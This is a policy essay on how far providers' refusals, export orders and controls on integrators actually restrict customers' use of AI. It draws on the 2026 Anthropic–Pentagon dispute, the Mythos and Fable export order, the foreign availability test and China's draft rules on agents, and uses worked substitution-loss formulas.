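| Deny a capability | The depot can't track employees with AI | Defeated if the new model does it about as well |
| Impose a condition | The depot gets the model but follows the rule | Defeated unless the new provider has the same rule |
| See what users do | The provider can spot tracking in its logs | Defeated for the old provider |
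| Gain time | Tracking starts later than it would have | Achieved for as long as the change takes |
| Not take part | The provider's own model tracks nobody | Achieved |

It is easy to overestimate how much time is gained by restricting one provider or model. A long changeover gains time only if the customer has to do without something in the meantime, and the Pentagon went on using Claude for most of the seven months it took to replace it.

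Anthropic did not want to take part in two uses, but it wanted to keep supplying Claude for everything else. It couldn't see the department's prompts, so it had no direct way to know whether Claude was already involved in either use. Withdrawing Claude altogether removes that doubt about future use, but not about past use.

A company can also narrow its own restrictions, as Google did when it went from avoiding a whole Pentagon programme to avoiding one kind of weapon. It left Project Maven in 2018, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions of that time. In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that, on the morning of the deal, Google dropped out of a Pentagon competition to build autonomous drone swarms.

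### How much a control removes

A simple estimate can show how much a customer loses. Let the old model be worth V a month to its user and the best replacement V′. The user has no model for D months, and the estimate covers T months in all. The control removes

V·D + (V − V′)(T − D)

The first part is the value lost during the gap. The second is the substitution loss once the replacement is working.

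Suppose, with invented numbers, that V = 100, V′ = 90, D = 2 and T = 24. The control removes 200 during the two-month gap and 220 over the remaining 22 months, for a total of 420 out of 2,400, or 17.5%. A customer with a second supplier already approved has no gap, so D = 0 and the control removes 10 × 24 = 240, or 10%. Each month of delay adds V′, here 90, to the customer's loss, because the replacement would have provided that much. Transformer reported that a draft White House memo directed agencies to use several AI providers. Doing so would reduce D for all of them.

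The result depends heavily on the quality of the replacement. If V′ were 109 instead of 90, the better service over 22 months would make up for the two-month gap, and the control would remove almost nothing. Over a longer period, the gap matters less and the share removed approaches the difference in quality, 10% in the example.

A customer that leaves because of a usage condition may also gain the use that the old provider had forbidden, so the condition is weakest against the customers who most want to break it. Suppose the depot values employee tracking at 5 a month. Over the 22 months with the new provider this adds 110, and the net loss falls from 420 to 310. If the depot valued tracking at more than about 19 a month, it would be better off leaving.

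The formula omits several costs:

- the engineers' work in adapting and testing the system
- the mistakes users make while they learn the new model's weaknesses
- any improvement in either model over the two years
- the money the provider loses

It also measures value to the user rather than harm to other people, so a control could remove little value and still prevent a serious harm, or the reverse. And because it is a single average, it doesn't show which tasks are affected. V′ = 90 could mean that the replacement does every task slightly worse, or that it does nine tasks as well as the original model and can't do the tenth at all, in which case the control has completely denied one capability.

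### "Someone else will supply it"

Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that the department could replace Claude when he told Amodei about its other vendors. If he was right, Anthropic had less leverage, because refusing would lose it a customer without changing what the military could do. But being easy to replace also weakens the case for punishing a provider, and Judge Lin used this point against the government. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

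The argument works only if another company has a model that is about as good, will sell it without the disputed limits, and can deliver it soon. This proved largely true for the general-purpose Claude, but apparently not for Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking skills. Lin's August ruling mentions news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around April 2026, even though the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer added that the agency's testers were reportedly impressed by how fast the model found security flaws. The agency probably wouldn't have worked around its own department's ban if it thought a rival's product would suffice. In the formula, V − V′ was large, and a refusal by Anthropic would have denied the agency something.

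Switching is also expensive for the customer, its other suppliers and the model provider. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Most of that cost came from the government's ban. A refusal with an orderly handover, which Anthropic had promised if the department chose to leave, would have been cheaper. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. A provider considering a similar condition could easily conclude that it would lose more than the customer.

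Anthropic's refusal also sent a political signal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. The dispute brought two questions about military AI before the courts and the public that would otherwise have stayed in a contract negotiation. A resulting change in policy is harder to find, as the Pentagon kept its demand for "any lawful use".

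Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but on this view Anthropic was not free to sell the model and keep a say in its use. The uncertainty is real for a military that depends on one supplier, but it is much smaller now that the department has several.

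### The terms that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

A condition that one provider proposes can still apply after that provider is replaced if other providers adopt it. According to Transformer, Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful governmental purpose", the same terms that OpenAI and xAI had accepted earlier in the year. By that account, none of the three companies adopted Anthropic's two limits.

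OpenAI is a partial exception. It said it shared Anthropic's red lines, and it soon added limits on surveillance to its agreement. These limits would meet Anthropic's concern only if they forbid some surveillance that the law allows, because a clause that bans only illegal surveillance leaves the department free to do everything it could do before.

OpenAI and the department had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published and Lin's ruling quotes, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. He wrote the memo hours after Anthropic lost the department as a customer to OpenAI, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. A safety layer limits the customer only if it can stop a request, or if someone outside the customer's chain of command can see what it records. The monitor on Anthropic's own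 Claude Gov could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read its scores.

Transformer reported that Google's agreement surprised and angered some of the company's employees, including AI researchers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded by proposing that the Pentagon be required to check, before it awards a contract, that people keep control of AI weapons. Because the duty would fall on the Pentagon, it would still apply if the supplier changed.

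Suppliers now also have a reason not to ask for limits. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling is troubling because it widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is not neutral, since it supported Anthropic in the case and its members sell to the government, but its worry is plausible. A company that proposed a restriction used to risk losing one contract, and it may now risk exclusion from a whole department's supply chain. The 2026 dispute probably did more to spread the Pentagon's terms than to spread Anthropic's.

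### The June 2026 order against two models

Governments can also restrict a single model. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, and in June the government used legal force. Transformer noted that no law required the company to agree to the spring request, and quoted Dean Ball, who called the arrangement an improvised licensing regime.

In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or providing them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to both AI models and access to them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5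 and Mythos 5 for everyone late that evening, according to Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Fortune, 2026). It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relied on Anthropic's description, in which the order cited only "national security authorities". The reasons became clearer when the order ended and *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reported that officials had feared users could get around the models' safeguards and misuse them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

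The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the decision to safeguards Anthropic had added. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* was more cautious because officials had not explained which changes or assurances persuaded them.

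The order shows that a provider's ability to withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for all its customers within a day, but it could not turn off the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon's networks. For customers on Anthropic's own servers, withdrawal was the strongest of the four controls.

The order named only two model families from one company, so customers could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, which might have been able to do the same things. Reports at the time focused on Anthropic and the government and contain little about what customers used instead. Customers with a decent fallback lost very little, by the formula's estimate. The order lasted 18 days, or 0.6 of a month. With the earlier values, a customer with no alternative would have lost 60 out of 2,400, and one that switched at once to a replacement worth 90 would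 have lost 6.

The objection is weaker for the uses officials feared most, which need the most capable models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at its July release, only matched closed models from that spring, before Fable 5. Someone who wanted Fable 5's full ability in June could not have downloaded an equivalent.

The 18-day order did little to deny a capability. It did better at gaining time and imposing a condition, if it was lifted in return for the added safeguards. But the safeguards cover only requests to Anthropic's models. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on the same general index. The new safeguards on Fable 5 therefore delayed access to that level of general ability by about four months for users willing to run an open-weight model.

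## Controls that cover several suppliers or the integrator

Export-control officials dealt with substitution long before language models existed. If one country refuses to sell a machine tool and the buyer gets an equally good one elsewhere, the seller loses a customer and the refusal denies the buyer almost nothing. US law has a test for whether such substitution has happened, and some groups of governments have agreed to consult each other before it does. Both are useful starting points for controls that cover more than one base model.

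### The foreign availability test

The test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's export-control agency. A US exporter can use it to challenge a national security control by showing that the buyer can get an equivalent from abroad. The Secretary of Commerce then decides whether four conditions hold:

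- The item is "available-in-fact", meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- The supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective. For a list of "controlled countries" that includes China and Russia, this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- The quality is comparable in function, technical approach, performance, upkeep and service life, and in anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

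If all four hold, the Secretary lifts the control or approves the disputed licence, unless there is a separate foreign policy reason to refuse it. The Secretary also lifts national security controls on similar but less advanced items. The president can override the finding for six months, or up to 18 with an extension, if lifting the control would harm national security. During that time the government must negotiate with the suppliers' governments to cut off the foreign supply, and the control ends if the talks fail.

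Exporters seem to use the procedure rarely. In a paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected two submissions, at 255 hours of work each. The regulation is also old, and its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

### Running the test on a base model

Suppose Anthropic had used this procedure to challenge the June 2026 order on Fable 5, with China as the destination and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the foreign equivalent. The government never published the order, so it is unclear whether the procedure would have applied, but the example shows which parts of the test a base model meets.

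Availability is the easy part. A Chinese company makes K3.1 Pro, and anyone can download it.

Moonshot also counts as a foreign source. Amazon's open-weight Ergo would not, because Amazon is American, so the test misses a model that an engineer in Beijing can download just as easily. The agency also considers how much a foreign item depends on US technology, which could complicate a claim about a model trained on American chips.

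A country that downloads a model once can make as many copies as it wants, but each running copy of a model this size needs at least eight of NVIDIA's newest processors. To meet the quantity condition, an exporter would have to show that China has enough suitable hardware for its military needs. For large models, the condition therefore depends mostly on chips, which the United States controls separately.

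Quality is the hardest condition to judge. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on a general index, but the comparison has to address the purpose of the control, and officials had reportedly worried about misuse. If they were worried about hacking, the evidence should cover hacking, where open models trail by more. The agency accepts evidence that the two items are interchangeable. An engineer could provide some by running the same scaffold with each model and measuring the substitution loss on the tasks that concerned officials, since showing only that the scaffold runs with both models would prove little.

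The test is also slow. If the agency had opened the case on 12 June, the Secretary would have had until 12 October to decide. The answer would probably have been no, because Kimi K3, released in July, had only matched closed models older than Fable 5. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the October deadline. The agency can reopen a finding when conditions change, but the order had ended four months before those weights came out.

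### Agreeing not to undercut a refusal

A president who overrides a finding has to ask other governments to stop supplying. Some groups of countries try to settle in advance how members will handle exports that another member has refused, using a "no-undercut" rule. One is the Australia Group, through which governments informally coordinate controls on goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) provide that if one member has refused a licence, a licence for an "essentially identical" export "will only be granted after consultations with that participant". Essentially identical means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same recipient.

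Under this rule, the second government must consult the first but can still approve the sale, and the guidelines leave the decision to its "sole and sovereign judgment". The rule also doesn't cover catch-all denials, in which a government blocks an unlisted item because it suspects the buyer's purpose. Refusing to let an army use a general-purpose model for one task would be closer to a catch-all denial than to a refusal to export a listed chemical, so the existing rule wouldn't cover the case that matters most here.

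It is hard to tell how well the practice works because governments share their refusals in confidence, so outsiders can't count how often another member supplied the goods anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the United States had not told the group about 27 licences it had refused since 1996, so other members could not consult about those refusals.

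### What providers would need

An equivalent among AI providers would need a shared description of what one provider had refused, a way to notify the others, and a date when the refusal expires. The Australia Group requires members to create a notification system that protects commercial confidentiality and to back their controls with legal penalties. AI providers could build such a notification system, but they cannot impose legal penalties.

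Suppose the depot's provider refuses to let it track individual employees and notifies the other providers. If the depot then asks one of them for the same thing, that provider calls the first to find out why it refused. This would help if the depot had hidden its purpose. It would have made little difference at the Pentagon, because OpenAI already knew what Anthropic had refused and why when it announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

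A joint refusal would take more value from the customer than a consultation would, but open-weight models limit the loss. In the earlier invented example, the customer lost 17.5% of the value over two years because of a two-month gap and a replacement worth 90 a month instead of 100. If every closed provider refused and the best open-weight model was worth 80 a month, the customer would lose 200 during the gap and 20 × 22 = 440 afterwards, for a total of 640 out of 2,400, or 27%. That is about one and a half times the loss when one supplier acts alone, but the customer would still keep nearly three-quarters of the value.

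US antitrust law is a serious obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors about whom they will serve and on what terms, and a good motive doesn't make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Governments in the Australia Group don't face this problem, so providers would be safer if a government ran the system, or if each company published its terms and decided alone. A buyer has more freedom. Hegseth could order that every AI contract include the same "any lawful use" clause, but suppliers that agreed with each other to reject the clause would risk a lawsuit.

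Government buyers would also object to the notices. A message explaining what a ministry wanted and why a provider refused could reveal a secret plan to several companies, some perhaps foreign. The Pentagon objected when one supplier limited lawful uses, and it would presumably see a coordinated limit as worse.

Some companies have written the opposite of a no-undercut rule into their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy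 had a similar clause in 2025, and the company promised to make the case for regulation to the US government if it used the clause. Google DeepMind's framework made the company's adoption of some measures depend partly on what other developers did.

The reasoning is the same as in the foreign availability test, since a safeguard prevents less harm when someone else supplies the same capability without it. Anthropic's promise resembles the negotiations that must follow a presidential override, but the company weighs the evidence itself, whereas the Secretary of Commerce does so under the test. OpenAI's condition of staying ahead of the rival is a weak limit, because the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further OpenAI can lower its own. None of these clauses would have settled the Pentagon dispute, because they concern safeguards against dangers such as biological weapons, not the terms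 offered to a military customer.

### How export rules treat open weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first US licensing rule for model weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It listed weights under "regional stability" rather than national security, so exporters could not have used the foreign availability procedure to challenge it. Instead, the agency included a version of the foreign availability test in the rule itself.

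Published weights were exempt. So was any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model and C_open the number needed to match the best open one, the rule applied when

C ≥ max(10²⁶, C_open)

If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without this licence. The agency reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when they could download a better one for free.

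The threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved, without an official's approval. But a Chinese company could have loosened an American export rule by releasing a better open model. And because the comparison used general benchmarks, a closed model that was average overall but unusually good at hacking could have gone uncontrolled.

The exemption also covered further training, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of C_open, whichever was higher. A company like EdgeRunner, which trains an open model on military documents, would normally stay far below that limit. Separate rules on end uses and end users could still apply.

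The agency exempted open weights partly because of conditions at the time. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". US policy has kept the exemption while open models have become much stronger. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the voluntary review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 also leaves out open-weight models, though this comes from a leak because the government won't publish the text.

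China's draft controls of 16 October 2026 make a similar exception for technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) lists the thresholds and finds that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the limit of two trillion parameters. The open versions of the first two would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would not.

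| | US rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | At least 10²⁶ training operations | At least 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |
| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt once public |
| Closed models weaker than the best open one | Exempt | In scope if they meet a threshold |
| Access through an API | Exempt | Exempt |
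| Agents | No separate control | In scope above set performance levels |
| Status | Rescinded | Consultation ended 15 November |

The word "already" in the Chinese draft, together with AsiaOne's report of simplified licensing for open-source exports, suggests that publishing a new model might need a licence even though copies of an old one do not. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Beijing used a licence to hold back the next Kimi, foreign users would keep the current one, but their best open-weight replacement would improve more slowly. That would slow substitution more than anything in the American rule.

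### China's draft reaches the scaffold

The Chinese draft also sets limits for agents, and these measure the scaffold and the model together. By 荣's account, an agent technology would need a licence if it met any one of these descriptions:

- It can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks.
- It can run at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent takes and with 85% consistency.
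- It can call at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

An agent falls under a second set of conditions only if it meets all of them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would completely ban exports of core technologies for agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government work. According to 荣, the ban would cover only those that reach a high level of performance.

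A scaffold can increase the share of jobs an agent finishes without any change to the model. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and any failure ends the job. The agent then finishes 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its jobs. If the scaffold notices each failure and retries the step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent finishes 82% of its jobs.

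Measuring the scaffold and model as a pair also creates a loophole. Suppose an exporter ships a scaffold with 200 tools and a modest model that picks the right tool 85% of the time. The product falls below the limit and needs no licence on this ground. The buyer then switches the scaffold to an open-weight model that picks correctly 93% of the time, and now has an agent the exporter would have needed a licence to ship. To close the loophole, officials would have to test the scaffold with the best model the buyer could get, rather than the one supplied with it.

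The Chinese government has already acted to stop the sale of an integrator. Manus, which developed its agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. 荣 reports that China's investment-screening office prohibited the deal in April 2026 and that Manus abandoned it in August. Manus had launched its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the government was protecting the software and engineers around the models, at least one of which was American.

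### Why the integrator is harder to replace

When the Pentagon changed models, the new ones used Maven's existing map, data feeds, permissions and screens. An integrator replacing Palantir would have to rebuild these or persuade Palantir to hand them over. US Central Command's version of Maven had 179 data sources in 2024. If connecting and securing each one took five working days, a modest figure invented for illustration, the job would take 895 days of work, or nine weeks for a team of 20 engineers, before they could start on the workflows. The new platform would also need its own security approval, and over 100,000 people would have to learn new screens.

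The foreign availability test gives the same result. Comparable quality includes upkeep and service life, so a rival to Maven would have to match its years of maintenance as well as its functions. An integrator's product would lack a foreign equivalent more often than a base model would.

The best argument for controlling the integrator is that limits on the integrator stay in place when the model changes, just as the depot agent still has no ordering tool after its model is replaced. A rule could require the integrator of a targeting system to log every query, keep certain data away from all language models, or have a named person confirm each target on a separate screen. Such a rule would have applied equally to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. It would also deal with mass surveillance better than a model's refusals, because the software around the model handles the whole series of requests.

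Some existing rules reach integrators. The US State Department's arms-export regulations cover military software and "defense services", such as helping a foreign army use or modify that software. A company that adapts targeting software for a foreign customer generally needs permission both to export the software and to provide the service. The Commerce Department's end-use rules can require a licence for ordinary commercial software when the buyer is a military or intelligence body in certain countries. Members of the Australia Group require authorisation even for unlisted goods and software once officials have told the exporter that the items may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows the items are meant for such weapons must tell the officials. These rules apply because of the buyer's purpose, so they don't need a definition of a scaffold.

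### Where controls on the integrator fail

Export rules don't restrict sales between an integrator and a buyer in the same country. Palantir needs no export licence to supply the Pentagon, so none of the rules in the previous paragraph would have affected the 2026 dispute. Limits on that relationship have to come from Congress, the courts or the contract, which the Pentagon writes.

Controls also do little about general-purpose scaffolds. Several good ones, including OpenCode and OpenHands, are public. US export rules mostly exempt published software, for the same reason they exempted published weights. A foreign ministry can copy such a scaffold, connect it to an open-weight model and have the basic loop working in a day. The data connections and approvals take far longer, but the ministry's own engineers can build them because the ministry already owns the data.

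A state with a large software industry can therefore do without a foreign integrator. China, for example, has its own models, agent companies and military researchers. A smaller state that buys its command software from abroad and has few engineers would find a lost integrator much harder to replace. Controls on integrators probably work best against such states and worst against the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

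Even a dominant integrator can be replaced if the customer has time. Project Maven kept growing after Google withdrew in 2018, which shows that the Pentagon can cope with losing a contractor. But Google's part was much smaller than Palantir's is now, so its withdrawal doesn't indicate how long replacing Palantir would take.

The Pentagon also has good reasons to make its integrator replaceable. Emil Michael's objection to depending on one model applies even more strongly to depending on one company that controls the data connections, the screens and the list of available models. Replaceable parts, which Hegseth's January memorandum already favours, protect the department if a contractor raises its prices, goes bankrupt or changes its mind. They also weaken any control that depends on one integrator. If the Pentagon had two approved integrators, a limit that only one of them accepted would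 fail as Anthropic's did.

A legal duty on the buyer, or on every integrator that sells to it, would still apply however often the department changed its models or its integrator. Congress could require that any system used for targeting keep complete logs and have a person confirm each target, whoever supplies the software. But the government would have to limit itself, and an outside body such as a congressional committee or an inspector general would need access to classified logs to check that it complied.
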